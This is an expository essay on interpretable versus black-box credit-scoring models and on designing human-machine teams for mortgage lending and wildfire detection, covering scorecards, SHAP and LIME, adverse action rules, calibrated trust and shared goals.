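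A score of 60 means odds of 10 to 1 that the applicant will repay, and every further 10 points doubles the odds:

odds of repayment = 10 × 2^((score − 60) / 10)

Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a 9.1% chance of default, which was the threshold when only the lender's money counted. That lender therefore approves anyone who scores 60 or more.

Consider an applicant with one late payment, debts at 45% of her income, a 12% down payment, one month's savings and a 12-year credit history.

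| Factor | Points earned | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 18 | 12 |
| Debts | 4 | 16 |
| Down payment | 12 | 8 |
| Savings | 2 | 13 |
| Credit history | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 49 |

Her chance of default is about 16%, so the lender refuses her. The reasons, in order, are her debts, her savings, her late payment and her down payment. She can check the addition herself and see that moving up one band on both debts and savings would bring her to 66 points and an approval. If the lender counted the household's gains and losses as well as its own, the cut-off would fall to 50 with no change to the points, and she would already qualify.

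Even a readable model leaves open how to rank the reasons for a denial. The points an applicant lost can be measured from the maximum or from the score of the average approved applicant. If the average approved applicant earns 28 points for late payments, 12 for debts and 9 for savings, the denied applicant's largest shortfall is in late payments, which becomes the first reason instead.

An engineer can get the points from data by fitting a logistic regression, which estimates the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the inputs. Multiplying the weights by 10 / ln 2, or about 14.4, and rounding the results gives points on this scale. Rudin warns that rounding tends to reduce accuracy. Her group's RiskSLIM algorithm searches directly for whole-number points between −10 and 10. It minimises the prediction error plus a fixed penalty for each factor used, so it keeps a factor only if doing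 so reduces the error by more than the penalty.

### Curves in place of bands

The scorecard has cliffs. An applicant whose debts rise from 42.9% to 43.1% of income loses eight points at once. An additive model replaces the bands with curves:

log-odds of default = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*_d(*x*_d)

Here each *x* is one input and each *f* is a curve fitted to the data. The curve for savings might fall steeply over the first few months' worth and then level off. A reader can find the applicant's position on each curve, read off that input's contribution and rank the reasons as before.

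*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes how one popular version, the explainable boosting machine, builds its curves. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree using one input, then fits another to the remaining errors using the next input. It cycles through all the inputs, sometimes for ten thousand rounds, taking such small steps that their order hardly matters. It then adds up each input's trees to get that input's curve.

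The algorithm can also add terms for pairs of inputs, which a person can plot but may struggle to interpret. In data from Lending Club, an online lender, Schwartz and colleagues found a pair term suggesting that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. Including nine pair terms improved their main measure by at most 0.4%, so a lender could drop them with little loss in performance.

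### Why a readable model might be just as accurate

Very different models often predict equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film that gives four conflicting accounts of a murder. If a dataset allows a large set of good models, and every complicated model has a simpler one close to it, then some of the good models are simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which this can be proved.

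Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that randomness in the outcomes makes the set of good models larger. When chance plays a large part, a complicated model fits accidents in the training data and does worse on new cases, so engineers have to simplify it anyway. Mortgage default fits this description because borrowers may lose their jobs or divorce after they apply. By this argument, an accurate, readable model probably exists, but a lender still has to find and test it.

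In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which asked entrants to build a black-box model that predicted whether borrowers would default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won the FICO Recognition Prize.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of model on the same 23 inputs. It scores them by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. The additive model scored 0.806, a neural network scored 0.792, and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, scored 0.789. These gaps are smaller than the variation between test samples. A single decision tree with seven end points classified about 72% of cases correctly, close to the best model's 74%.

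Both accounts of the contest come from Rudin's side. The dataset also appears to cover an unusually risky group, about half of whom defaulted, whereas few mortgage borrowers do.

The same experiment shows a limit to what readable reasons can tell an applicant. When the researchers scrambled the input for card balances, the logistic regression's error rose by 23% and the additive model's did not change. The additive model depended more on recent credit applications. A lender could therefore refuse the same person for different reasons depending on which of two readable and similarly accurate models it used. Those reasons would accurately describe how the model reached its score, but they would not establish what causes people to default.

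### How SHAP and LIME are computed

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of an applicant's file and records the black box's output for each. It then fits a simple model, often a weighted sum, to those outputs, giving the copies closest to the original the most influence. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Input *j* gets the average change in the prediction when its value becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could become known:

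φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *f*(S with *j*) − *f*(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, *d* is the total number of inputs, and *f*(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. Suppose the average predicted risk is 4%. It becomes 10% given only an applicant's card balances, 6% given only her late payments, and 16% given both. Card balances add 6 points on their own and 10 points when late payments are already known, so they are credited with the average, 8 points. Late payments add 2 points on their own and 6 when card balances are already known, so they are credited with 4. The two credits add up to the 12-point difference between her predicted risk and the average. Because 20 inputs form more than a million sets, software uses shortcuts to calculate the sum.

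LIME and SHAP can disagree even when both work as designed. Suppose a model adds 6 points of risk once debts pass 43% of income, and adds no more as debts rise further. For an applicant at 50%, LIME tests slightly higher and lower debts. The predicted risk doesn't change, so LIME gives debts no weight. SHAP compares her with applicants in general, most of whom are below 43%, and attributes most of the 6 points to debts. Both results are correct, because a small reduction in her debts would not change her predicted risk, but her debts are why it is above average.

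When inputs are correlated, the leading reason for a decision can also depend on which version of SHAP is used. Suppose an applicant's file contains two almost identical counts of late payments, and the model uses only the second, which adds 8 points of risk. Debts add another 6. One version of SHAP fills in unknown inputs at random from other applicants. It gives the second count all 8 points, so late payments are the leading reason. Another version fills them in from applicants who resemble this one in the inputs already known. The first count then predicts the second, so each gets 4 points even though the model ignores the first, and debts become the leading reason. Schwartz and colleagues add that SHAP sometimes gives one of two correlated inputs a positive contribution and the other a negative one.

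### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

In the United States, the order of the reasons has legal consequences. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give an adverse action notice to an applicant it turns down. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives the deadline for a denial as 30 days. Under section 1002.9(a)(2), quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the written notice must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them if she asks within 60 days.

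The lender has to give the principal reasons for its decision, so telling the applicant above that she scored 51 and needed 60 would not be enough. However, FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) explains that regulators let lenders choose how to identify the reasons, do not require them to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and discourage listing more than four or five. The regulation therefore does not require an interpretable model. A lender with a scorecard can find the reasons by subtraction, while a lender with a black box needs a tool that identifies them correctly.

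In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them against ticking the nearest item on a sample form when that item did not reflect the real reason. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025), which argues that lawyers can still use the circulars' reasoning in consumer cases. The withdrawal did not repeal section 1002.9, so lenders still had to give specific reasons.

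### Do the explanation tools work?

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, tested this with researchers at Stanford. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), they asked seven companies to explain the same underwriting models and ran several open-source explanation tools themselves. The main models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, all built on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017.

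Nobody had a complete account of the complex models to check the explanations against, so the researchers changed the inputs that each tool had named as important and measured how far the prediction moved. With the best tools, the prediction moved more than when they changed random inputs or closely correlated ones. With the worst, it sometimes moved in an unexpected direction. The gap between good and bad tools was widest on complex models, and no tool was best at every task. The better tools agreed more with one another, particularly after the researchers grouped related inputs, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late.

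These results weaken Rudin's blanket distrust of explanations, because a carefully chosen tool can find inputs that matter, but they do not show that the tool's explanation is complete. FinRegLab acknowledges that existing tools cannot directly identify interactions between inputs, such as late mortgage payments signalling much more risk on a $200,000 balance than on a $50,000 one. The models were for credit cards rather than mortgages, and JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard centre helped to fund the project.

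### London's case for accuracy over explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, takes the opposing view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism remains uncertain. London argues that this is responsible because testing has shown that the drugs work. Medicine has also adopted harmful treatments because the theory behind them sounded convincing. He therefore wants regulators to require proof that a model is accurate for a defined use, and warns that insisting on a readable model could harm patients if that model is less accurate.

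The comparison with drugs is weaker in lending because mortgage lenders mostly cannot run randomised trials, as drug companies can. An applicant also needs reasons even if the model is accurate on average. If the credit bureau has put somebody else's unpaid debt in her file, a notice that mentions the debt gives her a chance to dispute it.

Reading a model can also help show whether its accuracy is real. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images. The word identified the type of machine, not the disease. Such a network can do well in testing and fail at a hospital with different equipment. When Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data.

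### Measuring the loss of accuracy

The evidence from credit data depends partly on which readable model researchers test. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. That would be a substantial advantage over logistic regression, the industry's usual choice. Rudin accepts that linear models are often too simple, but argues that additive models and well-optimised trees can match black-box models.

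The Lending Club study supports her. Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from roughly the next three years. The AUC was 0.665 for logistic regression, 0.669 for XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, and 0.674 for the explainable boosting machine. Using more than ten of the available inputs did not substantially improve the results. They did not tune the models extensively, so a specialist might have got better results from XGBoost. About 20% of these borrowers defaulted, far more than in a normal mortgage portfolio.

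"About the same" also needs a definition, because a difference too small to see in a typical study could matter to a large lender. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 mortgage applicants would default. If a black box caught 82% of those defaulters instead of 80%, with no more false alarms, the lender would save another 24,000 dollars, or 2.4 million dollars over 100,000 applications.

A stronger design sets the acceptable loss in performance in advance. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) set it at 0.005 of AUC, then compared an explainable boosting machine, which people can read, with nine alternatives on health survey data. With the fullest set of inputs reported, the readable model scored 0.8430, the same as XGBoost, and the best alternative scored 0.8440. The readable model was therefore within the limit against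 every alternative.

To settle the question, a mortgage study would need to use this design, let advocates of each approach tune their own models on the same loans, and test those models on later years that included a fall in house prices. It would also need to measure costs across the range of approval thresholds a lender could defend, since ranking two applicants in the wrong order costs the lender nothing if both would be approved. None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions. Even a study that did would be limited by selective labels to the kinds of people lenders already approve.

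### Smoke is a different problem

A camera image either contains smoke or doesn't when it is taken, even if haze makes it hard for a person to tell, while a loan default depends on events that have not happened yet. Rudin treats image recognition as a problem whose outcomes have little randomness, and says that very complex neural networks dominate it. Her argument from noise is therefore no reason to expect a simple smoke detector to match them. A scorecard would not help either, because the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself.

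Engineers often explain image models with a heat map of the areas that influenced the output. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. She prefers a prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. In smoke detection, it could show an analyst which earlier plume a grey patch most resembles. Rudin reports that such networks have been nearly as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from, but her main example is identifying birds, so they would need to be tested separately on faint, distant smoke.

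The analyst also needs an explanation less than the refused borrower does. Each alert comes with a picture, so she can check for smoke herself once she knows where in the frame to look. Engineers have to check for missed fires separately, by testing the detector on known fires. Forecasting a fire's spread is more like forecasting default, because it depends on future weather. Rudin's argument for trying a readable model first also applies to spread forecasts if the inputs are measurements such as wind speed, slope and dryness.

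## The view that people and machines should work as a team

An analyst checking a smoke alert may have thirty seconds to decide whether to trust the detector or her own eyes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, argue that engineers should design for that decision as carefully as they design the model. They focus on human-machine teams, in which people and an AI system share a task and each depends on what the other does.

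A model that performs better on its own can perform worse in a team with people. Suppose 100 fires start within view of a camera network (all the figures here are invented). Detector A raises an alert for 95 of them, but it raises so many false alarms that the hurried analysts dismiss one real alert in five, and dispatchers hear about 76 fires. Detector B catches only 90 but raises far fewer false alarms, so the analysts dismiss only one real alert in twenty, and dispatchers hear about 85 or 86. Detector A would still score higher in a test of the software's sensitivity alone.

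Saenz, Revilla and Simón (2020), in *Designing AI Systems With Human-Machine Teams*, reached a similar view from more than 20 case studies of companies. They found that many organisations undervalued combining an algorithm's predictions with people's expertise and intuition, especially in working out what the decision was about.

### Matching the human role to the decision

Saenz and her co-authors ask managers to assess a decision in two ways before they design anything. A decision is closed if all the relevant variables are known and rules exist for handling them, and open if part of the problem is still undefined. It is low-risk or high-risk depending on how likely and how severe the harm would be. The person has a different job in each combination. The last column below shows where the systems discussed so far fit in this scheme.

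| Decision | Division of work | Human role | Their example | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, low risk | Software acts alone and people occasionally adjust it | Foreman | Warehouse robots | Filing an applicant's uploaded pay slips |
| Closed, high risk | Software acts, and a person steps in when it meets something it cannot handle | Sentinel | Delivery drones over crowded areas | Screening camera images for smoke |
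| Open, low risk | Software acts, and a person trains and corrects it | Coach | Picking social media influencers for a marketing campaign | Recommending films |
| Open, high risk | Software advises and a person decides | Companion | Radiology | Dividing crews among several fires |

A single mortgage application can move from one row to another. When an applicant has a steady salary and complete records, the decision is nearly closed. It becomes open when the loan officer hears that the applicant's employer is about to shut down, because the application has no field for that. Someone has to notice that the case has changed, and the software can't if nobody enters the news.

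The article also lists four capabilities that a team needs. Interoperability means information reaches the right party when needed. Authority balance determines who has final control, and when. Transparency means the person can see which variables, rules and performance measures the algorithm uses, while the system has a record of which decisions the person may make. Mutual learning means the software learns from people's decisions and people learn from its analysis.

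Authority can shift from people to software without anyone choosing it. TracPlus, a wildland firefighting technology vendor, describes alert platforms that used to send notifications after a human decision and now send them in place of that decision. It says many agencies never formally decided that this was acceptable. A vendor has its own reasons for raising the subject, but an agency can easily check the claim by listing every message its software sends without a person's approval.

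Mutual learning is harder in lending than the article suggests. If software learns from the cases in which underwriters overruled it, it learns to imitate them, but the lender can see whether they were right only for the loans they approved.

The sentinel's job is also harder than it looks, because that person has little to do for most of a shift and must then immediately understand an unfamiliar situation. The case studies are useful to designers because they describe how companies divided the work, but they are weak evidence that one way of dividing it produces fewer errors than another.

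In *Designing Trustworthy AI* (2019), Carol Smith of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argues that development teams should be diverse and agree on a shared set of ethics. Under her framework, teams should build systems that are accountable, de-risked, respectful, secure, honest and usable. The framework also includes activities for learning what people need and worry about, including usability tests of whether the audience understands how the system works.

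For a smoke detector, the developers might watch dispatchers handle alerts during a simulated busy shift, then ask them what they took "high confidence" to mean. If half answer 60% and half answer 95%, the label has failed, even though the model works as it did in the laboratory.

Smith's list resembles many others. MITRE's *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* (2023) notes that these competing frameworks overlap heavily and reduce to a few core principles, such as fairness, transparency and accountability. A list of qualities gives little help when two of them conflict. For example, hiding how a lender detects forged pay slips may be more secure, but disclosing it may be more honest. More concretely, Horvitz and colleagues recommend defining what people must do while the system is running, assigning each function to a specific individual, and revisiting the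 assignments as the model and people's expertise develop.

### What working together requires

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) bases its requirements on how people coordinate with one another. The participants must agree to work together, be able to predict and direct each other, and maintain common ground. The example of a dispatcher receiving a smoke alert shows what a machine must do to meet each requirement.

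#### An agreement to work together

The article calls this agreement the Basic Compact. It is usually unspoken, and it commits each party to the joint goal, which sometimes means setting aside its own short-term aims. A party that is about to drop out must also warn the others.

If fog covers a camera's lens and the dispatcher's screen shows no alert, she will assume there is no fire. Under the agreement between dispatcher and system, the screen should show that the camera has stopped producing usable images, and when it stopped. The dispatcher, in turn, should enter each planned burn before it starts and record whether each alert turned out to be a fire, because the developers cannot correct the detector without that information.

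Klein and his co-authors thought in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into such an agreement. Software has since become much better at conversation, and *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) gives this as one reason for the growing interest in teams in safety-critical work. A program that can report its own failure in plain English may still have no commitment to anything, but only the report matters to the dispatcher, and engineers can test whether it arrives.

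#### Mutual predictability

People plan their actions around what they expect others to do. Klein and his co-authors point out the irony that making software more adaptable can make it less predictable. For example, developers might retrain a detector in mid-season to ignore steam from a geothermal field. A dispatcher who has learned that the steam always triggers an alert would then see none, and she couldn't tell whether the detector would also ignore real smoke rising behind the steam. It would help to announce the change, test it on old footage of fires near the field, and save most updates for the winter.

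When drones share the airspace with crewed aircraft, physical safety depends on the drones being predictable, because a helicopter pilot carrying water through smoke has to know where they will be. In *Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming*, Al-Husseini, Wray and Kochenderfer (2024) plan an initial attack that combines crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

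#### Directability

Directability is the ability to change what another party does as conditions and priorities change. Klein and his co-authors suggest policies, which are explicit limits people can set on software without rewriting its code. The dispatcher might lower the alert threshold in one valley for twelve hours on a hot, windy day, or mute alerts from a planned burn until six in the evening. Both instructions should expire automatically, because a forgotten mute would hide the next real fire.

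Most work on trustworthy AI concentrates on explanation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, argues that transparency must be paired with directability, the ability of people to direct the system. An analyst might learn from an explanation that quarry dust is setting off a wildfire alarm, but she also needs a way to prevent more false alarms.

#### Common ground

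Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. Klein and his co-authors watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he telephoned to find out.

A dispatch screen can have the same fault. It should show who has opened an alert, when the camera took the picture, and whether anyone has sent an engine. The order of the information also matters. Horvitz and colleagues cite experiments in which order alone could affect how intelligence analysts interpreted information, so someone who reads "92% smoke" before looking at the image may see more smoke in it.

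*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, discusses similar ideas under the term "shared mental models", which include an understanding of how the equipment works and what each team member is good at. For the analyst, that might mean knowing that the detector doesn't get tired but confuses low cloud with smoke.

#### The price of coordination

Coordination takes time. If acknowledging an alert takes ten seconds, the 1,738 daily alerts in the earlier camera example would add nearly five hours of work. Klein and his co-authors count limiting this extra work as a challenge in its own right, and they warn that the usual remedy, an alarm at a fixed threshold, tends to sound too early or too late. They give the example of an autopilot that silently compensates for ice on a wing. The crew learns of the trouble only when the autopilot is near its limit,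 and then has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. A detector could avoid a similarly late warning by marking a faint plume as "watching" before its confidence is high enough to raise an alert, provided the mark doesn't require a response.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, has applied these ideas to wildfire. *CHAAIS* (Gladkova, Gandikota and colleagues, 2023), a framework by MITRE and US Forest Service authors, combines human-machine teaming with assurance, which broadly means evidence that a system behaves as its users need it to. Its case study is wildfire management. Dhanuj Gandikota, who leads MITRE's environmental AI work, says managers often find existing data too coarse, too old and too extensive to support their planning efficiently. MITRE's mapping tool, ART3MIS, therefore combines satellite and drone data into forest maps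 designed for that planning. Old data damages the common ground between a planner and a model, and a good interface can't repair it, because the model's data may describe a forest that has since changed.

### Calibrated trust

John Lee and Katrina See's review of research on automation has shaped much of the later work on trust. They define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always match trust because workload and self-confidence also affect it. For example, a dispatcher with six calls waiting may act on an alert from a detector she distrusts because she has no time to check it.

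Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish two failures. Misuse, or over-reliance, is trusting automation where it is unreliable, as when a loan officer accepts an approval recommendation despite a foreclosure on the credit report that the software missed. Disuse, or under-reliance, is rejecting automation that works, as when analysts stop opening alerts from a good wildfire detector after a week of false alarms from dust storms. Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, describes trust as calibrated when it matches the system's actual capabilities and performance, so that neither failure occurs.

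A person's trust in a system has to match what the system can do in each case. Suppose there are 100 smoke alerts, half on clear afternoons and half on foggy mornings. Thirty of the afternoon alerts are real fires, but only two of the morning ones are. A dispatcher who treats every alert as 32% likely to be a fire is right on average. Under the costs used earlier, she should send an engine at once whenever the probability is above about 29%, so she sends one to all 100. If she distinguished the two kinds, she would still send engines straight to the afternoon alerts but would have someone check the morning ones first. If the checks were always right, this would avoid 48 wasted trips costing $96,000, in exchange for about $10,000 in staff time and delay. Lee and See use the term "poor resolution" for this kind of problem, in which large differences in a system's capability lead to only small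 changes in a person's trust.

Designers mainly try to improve calibration by giving people better evidence:

- **Stated confidence.** The screen gives a probability, or says that six in ten alerts like this one were fires. The figure helps only if the model's probabilities are themselves calibrated.
- **Known limits.** The system identifies conditions it cannot handle. Desktop Underwriter's Out of Scope result does this for unusual loans, and a detector could do it for fog, darkness or distance.
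- **Track record by type of case.** The screen shows how the system has performed on similar cases, because an overall success rate hides the difference between clear afternoons and foggy mornings.

A track record is informative only if it covers enough cases. If two of 50 foggy-morning alerts turn out to be fires, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, with 95% confidence. A record of alerts also omits missed fires unless somebody adds them from other reports.

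Because of selective labels, lenders see whether approved applicants repay but learn almost nothing about whether rejected applicants would have. An underwriter who is too strict therefore gets little evidence that she is rejecting people who would have repaid.

Trust also changes as people gain experience. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) proposes managing trust throughout the work, with the team monitoring its progress towards its goals and the performance of every member, including the AI. A fire agency could do this in a ten-minute review at the end of each shift, where analysts discuss one alert they wrongly dismissed and one they wrongly believed.

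Calibrated trust alone does not guarantee good results. The National Academies committee reviews conflicting findings on this and cites an explanation that such trust makes no difference when the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. If a detector and an analyst misjudge the same 10% of images, perhaps because the smoke is very faint, knowing when to doubt the detector does not help. If they misjudge different images, an analyst who always knew whether to believe the detector would make no mistakes. An agency choosing between two equally accurate detectors should therefore prefer the one whose errors its analysts are better able to spot.

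Relying on software that is worse than a person can even make sense because, as the committee notes, it may free someone for a more important activity. During a large fire, an agency might leave the cameras in quiet areas entirely to the detector so that its best analyst can follow the fire front.

### Can a machine have integrity?

People look for more than competence in a colleague. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed that people judge each other's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant area. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, for reasons other than profit. Integrity is following principles which that person finds acceptable.

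The Modern War Institute's *Trust the AI, But Keep Your Powder Dry* starts from a similar trio of competence, character and caring, and notes that it is an awkward fit for a team that includes a machine. Benevolence, or caring, fits worst because Desktop Underwriter has no wishes for the applicant, good or bad. An applicant concerned about good intentions has to ask Fannie Mae and the lender about theirs.

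Integrity applies better to machines, because the 1995 definition concerns adherence to principles, not motives. Ethical integrity in a machine can then mean meeting two separate tests, that the system consistently adheres to its principles and that the people relying on it accept those principles.

The first is consistency, which engineers can measure. If a lender states that medical debts in collection do not count against an applicant, engineers can add such a debt to thousands of test files, leave everything else unchanged and see whether any recommendation changes. They also have to look for inputs that indirectly reveal medical debt, such as a sudden fall in savings after an illness.

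The second test is whether people accept the principle, which can't be settled by measurement. A dispatch model that ranks reports by the money an engine would save will consistently put a street of expensive houses ahead of a trailer park. Firefighters may find that disgraceful even if every prediction is accurate.

Experiments suggest that when a machine teammate acts unethically, it damages trust in a way that is hard to repair. In *Towards Ethical AI* (2022), Schelble and colleagues put 40 teams, each with two people and an autonomous teammate, through three simulated missions. In each mission the machine took either an ethical or an unethical action, then apologised or denied responsibility. Teams with the unethical machine had less trust in it and in the team as a whole, and neither the apology nor the denial restored that trust. Their scores did not suffer, so a manager watching only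 performance would have missed the loss of trust.

*Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews other research that connects trust with shared principles. Phillips and Malle found that people were more willing to forgive an AI's errors when they believed it was guided by sound ethical rules. Summerville and colleagues found that, in medical triage, members of the public and military medical experts were more willing to trust and delegate to an AI if they thought it made decisions as they would. Borders and colleagues found that medics would delegate to a colleague whose tolerance for personal risk differed from their own, as long as it was within a professionally acceptable range. But medics who ignored group membership themselves were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured patients from his own group.

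This evidence does more to explain why people trust a system than to show when they should. An underwriter with an unfounded suspicion of self-employed applicants might trust a model more because it also underrates them. Most of the research also concerns military or medical scenarios, and simulated missions don't carry the real risk of someone losing a home.

### What people say they want

*Position* argues that many people want AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, especially in high-stakes decisions. To test this, Keswani and his co-authors described three systems to 150 people in the United States in a survey. One system could not explain how it reached its output. Another explained itself accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way. The third explained itself accurately and reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would.

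86.6% of participants could imagine situations in which they would prefer the human-like one if all three were equally accurate. Of 16 specific uses, a statistically clear majority chose it for five, including advising on moral dilemmas, allocating scarce medical treatment, deciding bail, and choosing military targets.

The list of 16 also included deciding whether the participant qualifies for a loan or mortgage and which distress signals a search-and-rescue team should answer first. The paper does not name either among the five. Participants tended to favour the unfamiliar but explainable system for analysing investment risk and spotting card fraud. They may see a loan assessment as partly the same kind of statistical exercise, though the survey did not collect their reasons.

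When the participants named low-stakes uses of their own, "movie" was the commonest theme, and for high-stakes uses it was "medical". They then rated how much each of five qualities would increase their trust, on a scale from 0 to 5. Every rating was higher for high-stakes uses:

| Quality | Average increase from low to high stakes |
|---|---|
| Clear explanation, available in advance | 0.80 |
| Corrects the user's own errors and biases | 0.76 |
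| High accuracy and reliability | 0.65 |
| User can adjust how it decides | 0.55 |
| Decides as the user would, given time and information | 0.37 |

The quality that the paper advocates shows the smallest increase. Participants seem to have wanted a system that would explain itself and catch their mistakes even more than one that would think like them. These wishes conflict less than they appear to, since a person with more time and information would presumably make fewer mistakes.

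Participants were also told to assume that the systems were equally accurate, so the survey cannot show how many extra errors they would accept in exchange for a system they understood. The mortgage questions were written from the applicant's point of view, so they don't show what loan officers want from the software they use.

### Whose goal is the shared goal?

Teams are supposed to share a goal, and the National Academies committee warns against assuming that they do without checking. In a mortgage, three parties have money at stake, and none of their aims matches what the model predicts. The borrower wants a home she can afford to keep. The lender wants a profitable loan, and if it sells the loan, it passes on most of the credit risk. Fannie Mae, which takes on that risk, wants few defaults. A typical model predicts whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments within a fixed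 period. It would count a loan as a complete success even if the family skipped medical care to make every payment.

A wildfire crew leader wants to stop the fire in front of her, while the region needs to keep enough engines back for the next one. Suppose she sees the same fire on two different days, and on each day an extra engine would prevent another $30,000 of damage. On the first day, the chance of a second fire is 2%. With the earlier costs for the trip and for leaving the engine's own district uncovered, sending it costs $8,000, so it should go. On the second day, the chance is 20% and sending it costs $62,000, so it should stay.

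The committee says more generally that people may distrust an AI, even one that performs well, because it acts on more information than they have. A refusal with no explanation would look like a mistake to the crew leader, but a message that the engine is covering a named district on a day of high fire danger gives her a reason she can challenge.

National coordinators face the same conflict on a larger scale. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports that the group that sets priorities considers, among other things, protecting human life and staying able to respond to new fires. At the highest national preparedness level, at least 80% of the country's firefighting personnel are already committed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Interagency Wildfire Response Framework*, the initial attack can range from monitoring to aggressive suppression, and agencies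 sometimes manage a fire to benefit the land instead of trying to put it out. In those cases, a model that counts every burnt acre as a loss does not match the agency's goal.

Designers can write a shared goal down in three places. The objective is the quantity that the system tries to make as large or as small as possible. Constraints are limits that no gain in the objective can justify breaking. Override rules state who may depart from the recommendation, and what happens when they do. An agency and a lender might write:

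| | Wildfire dispatch | Mortgage decision |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Least expected damage across the whole region, counting the risk to districts left without cover | Greatest expected benefit, counting the household's gains and losses at an agreed weight |
| Constraints | Every report near an occupied house gets an engine; every town keeps one within 20 minutes | The payment leaves the household enough for basic needs; the model uses no prohibited information |
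| Override rules | The dispatcher can change any assignment at once and record the reason later | The underwriter can depart from the recommendation in either direction and must cite evidence |

The agreed weight in the mortgage column turns an argument about values into a number that people can inspect. Let *w* be the weight on the household's gains and losses, where 0 ignores them and 1 counts them as fully as the lender's. With the amounts used earlier, in thousands of dollars, the lender should approve when the probability of default, *p*, satisfies

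*p* < (6 + 14*w*) / (66 + 54*w*)

The limit is 9.1% when *w* is 0, about 14% when it is one half, and 16.7% when it is 1. An applicant with a 12% risk of default therefore gets the loan when *w* is one half, but not when it is 0 and the household doesn't count.

Sometimes the software can't satisfy every constraint at once. On the worst afternoon of the year, the agency may have more reports near occupied houses than it has engines, and software that can only return "no solution" is useless then. The agency has to decide in advance which constraint to relax first. The medics in Borders's research similarly distinguished differences they could tolerate from those they could not.

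Klein and his co-authors include goal negotiation among their ten challenges because a team has to adapt when its situation changes. Dispatchers can negotiate goals slowly by overriding the system. If they keep sending more engines to one canyon than it recommends, they may know that the canyon's only road out is narrow. The agency can then add the road to the system's objective. It should also check whether dispatchers are overestimating the danger because they remember one frightening fire there.

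### Tool or teammate?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to calling machines teammates. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that computers, however powerful, are tools, and that designers should give people control of them. The term "teammate" suggests that a machine shares responsibility, which it can't do because nobody can discipline or shame it. He also thinks the comparison encourages designers to imitate a human colleague when they could use features no colleague has, such as sensors that run continuously and displays that show a thousand camera feeds at once.

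Calling an AI system a partner affects how people describe a failure. "Our AI partner missed the fire" leaves nobody to question, whereas "The agency set the alert threshold too high in May, and no one reviewed it" identifies a decision and points to the people who made it.

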